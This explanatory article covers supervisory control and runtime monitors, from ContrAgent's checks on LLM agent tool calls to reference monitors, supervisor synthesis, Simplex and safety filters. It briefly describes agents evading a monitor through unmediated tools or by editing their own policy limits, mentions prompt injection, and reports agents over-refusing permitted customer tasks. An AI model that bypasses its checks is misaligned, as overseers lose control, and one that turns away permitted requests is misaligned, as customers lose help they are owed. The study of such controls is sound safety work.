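# Supervisory control of AI decisions by a monitor between planning and execution

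## What does it mean to put a monitor between planning and execution?

A supervisory control architecture divides an automated system into a part that proposes actions and a separate part that decides whether each action may take effect. Control theorists, aircraft engineers and computer-security researchers developed versions of this design decades ago for factories, flight controls and shared computers. Engineers now apply it to neural networks that steer machines and to language models that send emails, edit files or pay out money. In most of these systems, the part that proposes actions is large and hard to predict, while the part that decides can be a program short enough for a person to read in full.

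A *planner* proposes actions. It can be a search program, a policy learned by a neural network, or a language model. An *executor* carries out approved actions, as a motor does on a robot or a payment interface does in a shop. Before the executor receives a proposed action, a *monitor* outside the planner checks it against a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system may and may not do. *Runtime assurance* is the general term for checks and interventions that keep a system safe while it runs, in addition to any earlier proof or testing.

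### A refund of fifty dollars

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a refund request to explain ContrAgent, a monitor for language models with tools. Tools are functions in other software that the model can call by writing a structured request. In the example, a customer asks a shop's chat agent, which is one of these models, for a refund. The agent writes a call to the refund tool for $50. The shop's policy requires approval before any refund and sets the limit at $42. Approval has already been given, so only the amount breaks the policy.

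ContrAgent intercepts the call before the refund tool runs. It first reduces the call to a row of true-or-false values for whether it is a call to the refund tool (true) and whether the amount is at most $42 (false). It then feeds the row to a small state machine that it derives from the policy. The state machine also tracks whether approval came earlier in the session. This row puts it in a state that no later action could bring back into compliance, so the monitor rejects the call and no money moves. ContrAgent then removes the rejected call from its own record of the session, and the agent may try something else. ContrAgent would have passed a $40 request to the payment software unchanged.

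Unlike a simple filter on amounts, the monitor keeps a memory of earlier events. A $40 refund without approval looks harmless if one examines only the call, because the violation is in the order of events.

By default, ContrAgent refuses an action that violates a rule, but whoever writes the rule can choose a different response. The monitor can replace the action with a safe alternative, perhaps a $42 refund in the shop, or hand the case to a person. Whatever the response, the language model receives a short structured message that identifies the rule, explains the problem and, where applicable, suggests a next step, such as checking the policy before issuing a refund. A shop can refuse an action and wait, but an aircraft in flight can't safely do so. Monitors for such machines therefore need a *fallback controller*, a simple and trusted controller that takes over when the monitor rejects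 the planner's command.

The refund call is a *controllable* event in control theory because the monitor can withhold it. The payment service's reply is *uncontrollable* because the monitor cannot determine what the service sends back. ContrAgent can keep a suspicious reply from reaching the language model, but, as Xiao and colleagues note, suppressing a result does not undo whatever the tool did to produce it.

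Rules also differ in whether a monitor can enforce them by refusing an action. "No refund before approval" is a *safety property*, meaning that any violation happens at an identifiable moment, so a monitor can step in just before it. "Send a confirmation after every refund" is not a safety property, because at any point in the session the agent may still send the confirmation later. ContrAgent keeps such an obligation open, reminds the agent of it at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still does nothing.

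### Other places to put the rule

The shop could instead write its refund policy into the language model's instructions. That is cheaper and needs no extra software, but it leaves enforcement to the model, which might break the policy. The model also receives the instructions alongside other text, some of which may come from an attacker. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in an email or a web page to make the model follow the attacker's orders.

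Xiao and colleagues compared the two arrangements on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking, hotels and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. The table gives averages over the seven domains for an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
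|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent monitor | 90% | 98% |

Written instructions blocked most of what the monitor blocked, but they also made the agent too cautious, so it turned away customers whom the policy allowed it to help. The agent became more cautious as the policy grew longer, completing 87% of what it was permitted to do on tasks with one or two constraints and 18% on tasks with ten or more.

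The difference was larger when the researchers swapped in a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Blocking under written instructions fell from 94% to 45%, while blocking under the monitor stayed at 98%. These results call for caution because both models date from 2025, and a current model may well follow a written policy more faithfully. Another reason for caution is that two of the researchers, Xiao and Liu, work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source software.

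Another alternative is to check the logs afterwards, which can be done with the same rules. ContrAgent's state machines can run on a finished session as easily as on a live one. For safety properties, if the surroundings behaved as the rules assume, the replay finds a violation if and only if the live monitor would have found one. However, the replay finds it only after the customer has received the $50. A log check suits actions that someone can reverse, and it can also check obligations, like the confirmation message, that remain open until the session is over.

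The phrase "supervisory control" has an older and more common meaning that can mislead readers from industry. In process plants and remote robotics, it describes a human operator who gives a computer occasional instructions and watches its reports while the computer runs the control loop on its own. The process keeps running, and the operator steps in when something looks wrong. In the refund example, by contrast, each action waits for a verdict. A person may have a part in that design too, usually receiving the cases that the monitor escalates.

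### The reference monitor

Computer security specialists arrived at the same design while working on a different problem. In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to stop legitimate users from reading or altering anything they had no right to. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's answer, the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to access a file, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs as rows, resources as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

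Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism and gave a reason for each:

1. Nobody may be able to tamper with it. An attacker who can alter the check has removed it.
2. The system must invoke it always. If some programs have to run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to analysis.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

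The demand for smallness is stricter than it sounds. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates it with the mechanism's being capable of proof. Testing alone could not carry the weight. The Air Force already had "tiger teams" that tried to break into its systems, and Anderson observed that a team's success reveals a flaw whereas its failure reveals nothing: the security of the system is then simply unknown. (No known team had failed so far.)

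The requirements can reveal faults in a real system, such as the Honeywell 635, a commercial computer of the time. It had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of sorts. But programs had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write data, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always in force. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. The system was not safe from tampering either, since several teams had already broken in.

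The shop's agent can fail in the same ways. Suppose it has a general command line as well as the refund tool, and the command line can reach the payment database. If the monitor checks only the refund tool, the agent can bypass it by using the command line. Security engineers call the missing condition *complete mediation*, which means that every consequential action must pass the monitor before it takes effect. The agent could also authorise its own refund if it can edit the file that holds the $42 limit.

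It takes more care to assess how small a monitor is. ContrAgent checks each call with pattern matches, counters and a step of a state machine, without a language model. But Xiao and colleagues assume that the surrounding software reports events accurately, and a language model helped draft the rules, which people then reviewed. Any measure of the monitor's size therefore has to include the code that reports events to it and the process that produced its rules.

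Anderson also warned against adding security to a finished system. A monitor for a language model seems to be such an addition, since nobody redesigns the model to fit it. The warning applies less if developers design the tool interface around the monitor from the start, so that the model can never act without going through it. It applies fully to a monitor added to an agent that already has passwords and open connections.

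The reference monitor was designed for a limited job. It depended on the system to identify each user, on guards and locks to protect the building, and on the hardware to work.

### Layered robots

Roboticists had a more mundane reason to separate planning from execution. Planning software works with goals and abstract steps and can run slowly, while motors and sensors need commands many times a second. A common solution is to divide the software into three layers, with a planner at the top, the code that drives the hardware at the bottom, and a middle layer that turns each step of the plan into commands and monitors their execution.

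In *CLAPLEX* (2023), by Vapsi, Borrajo and Veloso, a compiler translates a plan into a program and inserts a check between one action and the next. One example plan sends an office robot to a new spot, has it greet a person there, and moves it on. After the first move, the program tests whether the conditions that the rest of the plan needs still hold, and halts if they do not. This layer is not yet a monitor, because it only checks whether the plan can still succeed. A plan to drive through a glass door would pass if nothing in the planner's model of the office made that step impossible. The checks also derive from the planner's own description of the world, so an error in that description affects both the plan and the checks.

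Researchers at LAAS, a French public laboratory in Toulouse, built robots with a decision layer, which plans and supervises the mission, and a functional layer, whose modules operate the sensors and wheels. In the early 2000s Félix Ingrand and Frédéric Py added an execution-control layer between the two to check every request from the decision layer. *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (Py and Ingrand, 2004) describes how they built it. Engineers write a model of the robot's acceptable and dangerous states, including when a module may accept a request. Software compiles the model into a decision diagram, a compact structure that gives an answer within a bounded time, which matters because the robot may be moving while it waits. Engineers can also examine the diagram before the robot runs to establish that certain sequences of events can never occur.

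On the laboratory's own mobile robots, the checker caught design errors in the decision layer in real time. Py and Ingrand say these errors would have had disastrous consequences. They were ordinary programming mistakes in complicated software; the robots were not under attack, and their planners had not learned anything from data. The checker controlled only which services the modules ran and in what combinations, so it did not cover faults inside a module, such as the one that turns the wheels.

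The central technique of supervisory control theory is also to derive the checker from a model instead of writing it by hand. The derived checker is called a *supervisor*.

### The claim

The shop, mainframe and robot examples all rest on one argument. Let *S* be the set of action sequences that the specification allows, and suppose that *S* restricts only actions that the monitor can withhold. The monitor lets an action through only if the sequence so far, with the new action added, stays within *S*. Then everything the system does stays within *S*, whatever the planner proposes. This holds even if the planner is buggy, confused, misled by planted text or hostile, because the argument doesn't depend on the planner's reasoning. If the argument is sound, people can use the monitor to argue that a system is safe, without trusting or even understanding its planner.

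The argument does not show that a monitored agent will be useful. A monitor that refused every call would satisfy it, and the language-model judge on SOPBench came some way towards that: it blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted ones. A monitor also does not make a planner more competent. When Xiao and colleagues moved to the weaker model, ContrAgent blocked as much as before, but the share of permitted tasks that the agent finished fell from 90% to 68%.

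The argument about *S* also shows only that the system stays within *S*, which people wrote. The same researchers ran their rules over recorded SOPBench sessions from 23 language models. ContrAgent's verdict on a given session does not depend on which model produced it, yet the share of unsafe sessions that the rules caught ranged from 55% to 100% across models. Over all 5,435 unsafe sessions, it was about 75%. The lowest figure was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the 98% in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to situations that their rules did not cover, and how often a planner gets into such situations depends on the planner. The case for an external monitor therefore also depends on people being able to write the rules, and check that they are the right ones, more reliably than they could check the planner itself.

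## How can a supervisor be computed from a model of the system?

The argument about *S* rests on the assumption that the specification restricts only actions that the monitor can withhold. Many useful specifications also restrict events that it cannot withhold. Suppose a factory requires that the buffer between two machines never overflow. An overflow happens when the first machine finishes a part while the buffer is full, and the monitor cannot stop a machine from finishing once it has started. The monitor therefore has to refuse an earlier action, and which action it should refuse depends on everything that could happen between that action and the overflow.

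In the 1980s the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham showed how a program can compute a supervisor from a model of the system. Their paper *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) set out the basic theory. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that at first computer scientists dismissed the theory as trivial and control engineers dismissed it as impractical. One reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal to receive the paper accepted it.

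### Plants, events and supervisors

The theory describes the uncontrolled system, or *plant*, as an *automaton*, which is a set of states connected by arrows labelled with events. *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) uses an office printer as an example. The printer is idle, working or broken. A "start" event takes it from idle to working, and it returns to idle when the job finishes or someone cancels it. A paper jam takes it from working to broken, and a repair makes it idle again. An automaton also has an initial state and some *marker states*, which stand for a finished task or another condition that the system should always be able to reach. The basic model records the order of events but not their timing.

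Engineers then sort the events into controllable and uncontrollable ones. Starting a print job is controllable, while a paper jam is not. In an industrial plant, commands to motors are usually controllable and sensor readings are not.

A supervisor is a function. Its input is the sequence of events so far, and its output is the set of events that may happen next. That set must include every uncontrollable event, because the supervisor has no power over those. It can disable a controllable event but can never make one happen. Wonham and his colleagues chose the word "supervisor" for this reason, since engineers usually expect a "controller" to force things. Somebody or something else, such as an operator or a planner, has to choose among the events that the supervisor leaves enabled. (A later version of the theory adds a clock, and its supervisors can use certain events to pre-empt the next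 tick, which is a way of forcing an action before a deadline.)

### The algorithm

The program needs a plant and a specification. Engineers often write the specification as a second automaton. The shop's rule about refunds, for example, needs only two states, "not yet approved" and "approved". The program runs the two automata side by side, so that each combined state records both the condition of the plant and whatever the rule requires the supervisor to remember. Some combined states are forbidden. The program then does the following:

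1. It removes every forbidden state.
2. It removes every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and keeps doing so until it finds no more.
3. It removes every state from which no path through the remaining states reaches a marker state.
4. It repeats the last two checks until neither removes anything.

In each remaining state, the supervisor disables the controllable events that lead to a removed state and enables all the others.

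The checks are repeated because one removal can make another necessary. Once a dead end is removed, any state from which an uncontrollable event leads into it must be removed too, and that may cut off the only route from some other state to completing the task. The process must stop, since there are finitely many states and the program never puts one back. The order of the checks affects the running time but not the result. *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025) describes CIF, an open-source modelling language and toolset that originated at Eindhoven University of Technology. CIF looks for dead ends first and uncontrollable events second.

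If the program removes the initial state, no supervisor can enforce the specification on that plant, and the engineers have to change the plant or the specification. For instance, *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) used synthesis to show that a software-release agent needs a step the supervisor can still refuse after a rollout has begun.

### Two machines and a buffer

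In the factory, machine 1 takes a part from an unlimited supply, processes it and puts it in a buffer that holds one part. Machine 2 takes the part from the buffer and processes it further. Each machine is idle or working, and the buffer is empty or full, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The supervisor can prevent either machine from starting but not from finishing. Machine 2 can start only when the buffer holds a part. The task counts as finished when both machines are idle and the buffer is empty.

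An overflow would be a ninth state, which the specification forbids. Machine 1 causes an overflow if it finishes while the buffer is full. Once machine 1 is working, it may finish at any moment, so the program removes both states in which it is working and the buffer is full. The program then finds nothing more to remove, because the task can still be finished from all six remaining states, and the only way from them into the removed states is to start machine 1, which the supervisor can prevent.

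| Machine 1 | Buffer | Machine 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | empty | idle | machine 1 may start |
| working | empty | idle | no start is possible |
| idle | full | idle | machine 2 may start, machine 1 may not |
| idle | empty | working | machine 1 may start |
| working | empty | working | no start is possible |
| idle | full | working | machine 1 may not start |
| working | full | idle | removed |
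| working | full | working | removed |

The supervisor therefore needs only one rule, that machine 1 must not start while the buffer is full. An engineer could have guessed this rule, but in a hurry might have chosen a stricter one, such as letting only one machine run at a time. That would also prevent overflow, but it would waste time because machine 1 couldn't make the next part while machine 2 worked on the previous one.

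In a version of this process that Zavatteri teaches, a working machine can also break down, which destroys the workpiece, and the machine must then wait for repair. This version has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 states, and the program removes the three in which machine 1 is working and the buffer is full. Three more states, in which machine 1 is broken and the buffer is full, pass every check, but the system can no longer reach them because machine 1 would have to break down while working with a full buffer. CIF has an optional check that removes such unreachable states. Hendriks and colleagues say that engineers generally find the results more intuitive with this check, because the supervisor's conditions no longer include situations that cannot arise.

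Neither version of the factory contains a dead end, so a better example of one is the maze in Ramadge and Wonham's survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). A cat and a mouse move between five rooms, numbered 0 to 4, each through its own doors. The supervisor can close any door except a two-way cat door between rooms 1 and 3. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started.

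Of the 25 combinations of positions, the program first removes the five in which the animals share a room. It then removes the two in which one animal is in room 1 and the other in room 3, because the cat could walk through the open door at any time.

The program also removes the state with the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3. No uncontrollable event can bring the animals together from there, but the supervisor would have to close all three of their doors, and both would be stuck for good. The cat's two doors lead to room 1, which the program has just ruled out, and to room 3, where the mouse is. The mouse's only door leads to the cat. The resulting supervisor lets only one animal at a time leave its starting room, a rule few people would have written down on first reading the two requirements. Once the cat has left room 2, for example, the mouse has to stay in room 4 until the cat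 returns.

### Why no safe supervisor permits more

Ramadge and Wonham wanted a supervisor that is both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it forbids only what the specification requires it to forbid. The algorithm computes such a supervisor, and the proof that it does so is short.

The computed supervisor permits everything that any other supervisor permits, provided the other supervisor obeys the specification and always leaves the task possible to finish. Let S be the set of states that the system can visit under the other supervisor. No state in S is forbidden. No uncontrollable event leads out of S, because the other supervisor could not have prevented that event. From every state in S, some path within S reaches a marker state. The algorithm would have no reason to remove a first state from S, because the rest of S would still be there, including the targets of the state's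 uncontrollable events and its path to a marker state. All of S therefore remains. The computed supervisor enables every event that leads from one remaining state to another, which includes every event that can occur under the other supervisor.

The result is also nonblocking. When the algorithm stops, each remaining state has a path to a marker state through other remaining states, and the supervisor disables no step on that path. This guarantees only that the task *can* be finished. The system doesn't have to take the path, so the cat may wander between rooms 1 and 3 forever. Engineers who need a guarantee that something will eventually happen must check it separately, and Hendriks and colleagues recommend doing this with model checking, an automated search through a model's behaviour.

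Whether a supervisor is maximally permissive also depends on the model. If engineers label an event uncontrollable when they could prevent it, the algorithm will forbid more than it needs to. The opposite mistake is worse, because the supervisor's design will then depend on blocking an event that it cannot block.

### When does a supervisor exist?

Ramadge and Wonham stated the theory in terms of sequences of events as well as states, and this gives an exact condition for what supervision can achieve. Let *L* be the set of all event sequences that the plant can produce. Let *K* be the part of *L* that the designers want to keep, where *K* contains the beginnings of all its own sequences. *K* is *controllable* if an uncontrollable event can never lead out of it. That is, if a sequence *s* is in *K*, the event *u* is uncontrollable, and the plant can produce *s* followed by *u*, then *s* followed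 by *u* is also in *K*. Writing Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events, the condition is

*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*.

For any nonempty *K* of this kind, a supervisor that produces exactly *K* exists if and only if *K* is controllable.

In the factory, let *K* be all sequences without an overflow. The sequence "machine 1 starts, finishes, starts again" is in *K* because nothing has overflowed. But if machine 2 has done nothing yet, the plant can continue the sequence with "machine 1 finishes", which causes an overflow and takes it outside *K*. So *K* is not controllable, and no supervisor can permit all of it.

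The next best thing is the largest controllable subset of *K*, which always exists and is unique because the union of controllable sets is controllable. Any sequence in the union belongs to one of the sets, and an uncontrollable event cannot lead out of that set. The union of all the controllable subsets of *K* is therefore controllable and contains all the others. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* (1987), showed that when the automata are finite, a program can compute this set by repeating one trimming operation until nothing changes. If the plant has *m* states and the specification has *n*, *mn* rounds are enough.

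This assumes that the supervisor observes every event. Suppose the factory's sensors report when machine 2 finishes but not when it takes a part from the buffer. After machine 1 finishes its first part, the supervisor cannot determine whether the buffer is still full. Starting machine 1 again is safe only if the buffer is empty, so the supervisor has to prevent it until it observes machine 2 finishing. As a result, the two machines can never run at the same time.

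The general condition is *observability*. *K* is observable if two event sequences that look the same to the supervisor never require different decisions about the same next event. A supervisor with limited observations can produce exactly *K* if and only if *K* is controllable and observable.

Observability, unlike controllability, can be lost when two sets are combined, so there may be no single best supervisor. For example, an operator can open two valves once the supervisor unlocks them, but must never open both, and no sensor shows whether either has been opened. The supervisor can safely unlock either valve but not both, because it would not observe the first one opening and so would not know when to lock the other. Neither choice permits everything the other does, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one.

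Finding a good supervisor also becomes much harder. Ramadge and Wonham class the general problem as NP-complete or worse, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. A common remedy is to require a stricter condition called *normality*, which guarantees a unique largest solution. Ramadge and Wonham applied it to two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, where the detectors miss one of the crossings between sections. The supervisor keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section. Under normality, however, the supervisor can generally disable only events it can observe, so the largest solution may be empty even when a workable supervisor exists. Wonham and colleagues describe a newer condition, *relative observability*, which is stricter than observability but less strict than normality. It also guarantees a largest solution,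 usually a more permissive one, and lets the supervisor disable events it cannot observe.

### State explosion

The bound of *mn* rounds can still be large, because each new component multiplies the number of states. *N* machines with *k* states each have *k* to the power *N* states in combination. Wonham and colleagues calculate that ten machines with five states each give about 10 million. In the worst case, any synthesis algorithm needs time and memory that grow exponentially, as Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues note, although some real problems are easier.

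One remedy is *modular* synthesis, which computes a small supervisor for each rule and enables an event only if every supervisor enables it. Ramadge and Wonham tried this on a factory in which two machines feed a buffer with three slots and a third machine empties it. All three machines can break down. The rules are that the buffer must not overflow, the third machine must not take a part from an empty buffer, the first two machines must be repaired in the order they broke down, and the third must be repaired before either of them. A single supervisor for all the rules had 96 states and 302 transitions, too many to draw in the paper.

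The modular supervisors did exactly the same job with a few states each. The one that prevents overflow tracks only the number of free buffer slots minus the number of feeding machines now working. When this difference reaches zero, neither feeding machine may start. This generalizes the rule from the two-machine factory, since it reserves a slot for each part already on its way.

Small supervisors can conflict, however. Suppose one keeps machine 1 from starting until machine 2 has been serviced, and another delays that service until machine 1 has completed a run. Either rule would be harmless alone, but together they stop the factory. Ramadge and Wonham rule this out by requiring that any unfinished sequence both supervisors allow can be completed in some way that both allow. Checking this condition can require the large combined model that the modular method was meant to avoid. A hierarchical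 design, in which a high-level supervisor works with a simplified model of the plant, has a similar problem. If the simplified model leaves out too much, the high-level commands don't work as expected on the real plant, and adding the details needed to fix this can make the model as large as the original.

Another remedy is to keep one supervisor but describe its states with conditions instead of listing them. The condition "machine 1 is working and the buffer is full" describes two states in the small factory and would describe millions in a large one, but its length would be the same. CIF stores such conditions as decision diagrams, a kind of structure that Py and Ingrand also used in their robot, and carries out every step of the algorithm on the diagrams. The resulting supervisor is a list that gives, for each controllable event, the condition under which it may happen.

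The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. Hendriks and colleagues show that a diagram for "*a* and *b*, or *c* and *d*" has four decision points with the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, but six with *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*. Much of the engineering in CIF goes into guessing a good order. The guesses usually help but are not guaranteed to, and the researchers say the most complex models still need faster methods.

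### Petri nets and monitor places

A *Petri net* models the plant with *places* that hold marks and *transitions* that take marks from some places and add marks to others. A transition can occur only if the places it takes marks from hold enough of them. Petri nets suit counting because the state of the system is the number of marks in each place. A buffer with 50 parts is one place with 50 marks, whereas an automaton would need a separate state for each possible number of parts.

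A rule about numbers becomes an inequality, which a single extra place, called a *monitor place*, can enforce. For the rule "never more refunds than approvals", the monitor place holds a mark for each unused approval. Each approval adds a mark and each refund removes one, so no refund can happen when there are no marks left. Gu and Zhu point out that the monitor place works for any number of approvals and doesn't require listing states, whereas a finite automaton needs a limit fixed in advance.

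Uncontrollable events require the same foresight as before. In the two-machine factory, the obvious inequality is that the buffer holds at most one part. To enforce it directly, the monitor place would have to stop machine 1 from finishing, which nothing can do. A slightly stronger inequality solves the problem:

parts in the buffer + parts in machine 1 ≤ 1.

The monitor place for a one-slot buffer starts with one mark, which represents the free slot. Machine 1 takes the mark when it starts, and machine 2 returns the mark when it removes the part from the buffer. For a buffer with 50 slots, the engineer only has to change the number of starting marks to 50.

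Monitor places can block one another, as modular supervisors can, so adding them does not guarantee that the task can still be finished. To prevent such blocking, Gu and Zhu require a net with finitely many reachable states and compute the supervisor over those states. Synthesis then takes more computation as the number of reachable states grows, so the Petri net makes the model smaller but does not eliminate state explosion.

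### A lock in Tilburg

*Supervisory Control Synthesis for a Waterway Lock* (Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to Lock III in Tilburg, the Netherlands. A lock raises and lowers boats between two water levels in a chamber with gates at both ends. An operator in a remote control centre watches camera images and has 25 buttons for the gates, valves and traffic lights. The supervisor sits between these buttons and the machinery. It can disable commands to the machinery, but button presses and sensor signals are uncontrollable. One rule forbids opening a gate while the water levels on its two sides differ or while anything at the other end of the chamber is open.

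The researchers built the plant from one small automaton for each lamp, valve, sensor or button, most with two to seven states. Together the automata have 6.0 × 10³² states. From these and 234 requirements, CIF computed the supervisor in a few seconds on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. The supervised system has 6.0 × 10²⁴ states. Another program translated the supervisor into about 12,000 lines of code for an industrial controller, which the team ran in an experimental set-up, not on the lock itself.

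Most published applications had stopped at about that point. In 2018, Wonham and colleagues still found few realistic industrial uses. They blamed engineers' lack of experience with automata and, more seriously, a lack of software fit for industry. One exception is a cruise control system for a Toyota Prius, whose synthesised controller was driven in real traffic. The system is one of the test models that come with CIF.

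After pilots that included the swing bridges at Den Oever, the Dutch roads and waterways agency Rijkswaterstaat has since decided to use synthesis in all renovations of movable bridges and locks, according to TNO-ESI's *Successful collaboration with RWS* and IO+'s *Synthesis-Based Engineering for bridge and lock renovations* (2025). TNO-ESI, a research institute that helps develop the software, took part in the work. The agency's program manager says the method saves a lot of time but gives no figure.

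The agency uses synthesis to get the requirements right before it invites companies to bid. Its staff can simulate the supervised bridge, show operators how it will behave, and correct the rules while changes are still cheap. The agency then includes the models in the tender documents, and the winning company writes the control software itself. The guarantee from synthesis therefore covers the model of the bridge, and whether it also holds for the finished bridge depends on that software.

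## When should a monitor take over from a controller that nobody has verified?

The supervisor in Tilburg can simply withhold an unsafe command, but the monitor in a moving car or aircraft should hand control to the fallback controller while the fallback can still avoid an accident. To work out the last moment for doing this, engineers need a model of how the machine moves under the fallback, and they must allow for the time until the monitor's next check.

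### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the best-known design of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*. An unverified high-performance controller acts as the planner and normally runs the machine. A second controller, the fallback, performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A switch passes on the planner's commands as long as the fallback could recover from their consequences, and otherwise gives control to the fallback.

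In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one works but cannot prove that the fast one does. They can still use the fast one if they only let it rearrange the items in a list, not add, delete or alter any. A short check then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person does the first sort instead of the fast program.

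A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha's solution checks only whether the fallback could still stabilise the machine after the command. If it could, the switch allows the command. A planner can therefore waste fuel or miss its destination without triggering the switch.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Boeing wrote the normal flight-control software specially for this aircraft, and it optimises control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within conditions where the secondary controller can keep it stable. Sha counts the 747 laws as simple because engineers understand them well and have little left to verify.

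A manufacturer could instead pay for three complex controllers and let them vote. Sha's article uses a small model to compare such options, and Foo summarises the model in class slides also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The chance that a program works is *e* to the power −*C*/*E*, where *C* is its complexity and *E* is the effort spent on it. If one team with the whole budget would write a program that works 90% of the time, three teams with a third of the budget each would write programs that work 73% of the time, and a majority of the three would be right 82% of the time. Voting does better in this model once the single program would work about 96% of the time, but only if the three programs fail independently, which Sha thought hard to achieve in practice. Halving a program's complexity has the same effect as doubling the effort, so the same effort makes a simple fallback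 more reliable than a complex controller.

Sha's group at the University of Illinois built a public demonstration called Telelab. Visitors to its website could upload their own software to control a real inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless something keeps correcting it. They could also add bugs on purpose. When the control deteriorated, Telelab took over and kept the pendulum upright.

### The recoverable region

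A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't broken the rule against hitting walls, but it will. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this example to distinguish the states that a rule allows from the smaller set of states that are safe. This smaller set, the *recoverable region*, contains every state from which the fallback can keep the machine within the rules from then on. The car's momentum plays the same role as the uncontrollable "finish" event in the factory.

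Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The planner wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², the fallback can brake at 8 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. If the monitor allows the acceleration, it cannot intervene until the next check. By then the car has travelled

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

and its speed is 20.2 m/s. To stop from that speed, it needs another

20.2² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25.50 m.

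The monitor therefore allows the acceleration only if more than 27.51 m of road is free. With 26 m free, the car is still in the recoverable region, because it could stop in 25 m if it braked at once. But if it accelerated until the next check and then braked fully, it would hit the wall at almost 5 m/s.

The result depends on the brakes. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs about 53 m instead of 27.51 m. A monitor still set for a dry road would allow the acceleration with 28 m free, and the car would hit the wall at about 14 m/s. Engineers can guard against this by including a range of disturbances in the model and requiring the fallback to recover from all of them. The monitor then intervenes earlier than necessary on a dry road.

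A car in a straight line has only two variables, position and speed, so one formula describes its recoverable region. For machines with more variables, Sha's article describes a geometric method. Engineers treat each state as a point in a space with one dimension per variable, where the machine's limits enclose a flat-sided solid. They then compute the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the solid and that the machine cannot leave while the fallback is in control. The switch gives the fallback control when the machine's state reaches the surface of the ellipsoid. The method works best for machines whose equations are linear or nearly so. The ellipsoid leaves out any recoverable states in the corners of the solid, so the switch may act too early.

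The monitor can instead simulate the fallback while the machine is running. Before it allows a command, it predicts the next state and simulates the fallback from there until the machine reaches a state known to be safe. That could be a standstill for a car or a circle in clear air for an aeroplane. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this takes much less advance analysis and copes better with changing surroundings, but that long predictions are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

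The switch also needs a rule for returning control. Suppose it returns control as soon as a check permits, the car has 27 m free, and the planner always commands acceleration. The fallback brakes fully for 0.6 seconds. The planner then accelerates for one step, which uses up nearly all the spare distance, and the fallback brakes fully again until the car has almost stopped. Engineers call such rapid switching *chattering*. It wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the machine meets a separate condition, which may include a person's approval.

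### Safety filters

A *safety filter* alters the planner's command as little as possible instead of replacing it with the fallback's. The most common kind uses a *control barrier function*, a quantity *h* that is positive inside the recoverable region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car, *h* can be the distance that would be left over if it braked fully now:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/16,

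where *d* is the free distance and *v* is the speed. If the car accelerates at *a*, then *h* changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *a*/8). The control-barrier condition limits how fast *h* may shrink:

−*v*(1 + *a*/8) ≥ −α*h*.

Engineers choose the positive constant α. At the edge of the region, where *h* is zero, only full braking satisfies the condition. Further inside, *h* may shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

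Many accelerations may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the planner's request. It minimises (*a* − *a*ₚ)², where *a*ₚ is the requested acceleration, subject to the control-barrier condition and the physical limits of the car. Here the answer is the smaller of *a*ₚ and 8(α*h*/*v* − 1). For a machine with several controls, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem to choose all the commands together. If the commands enter the equations of motion linearly, this problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly.

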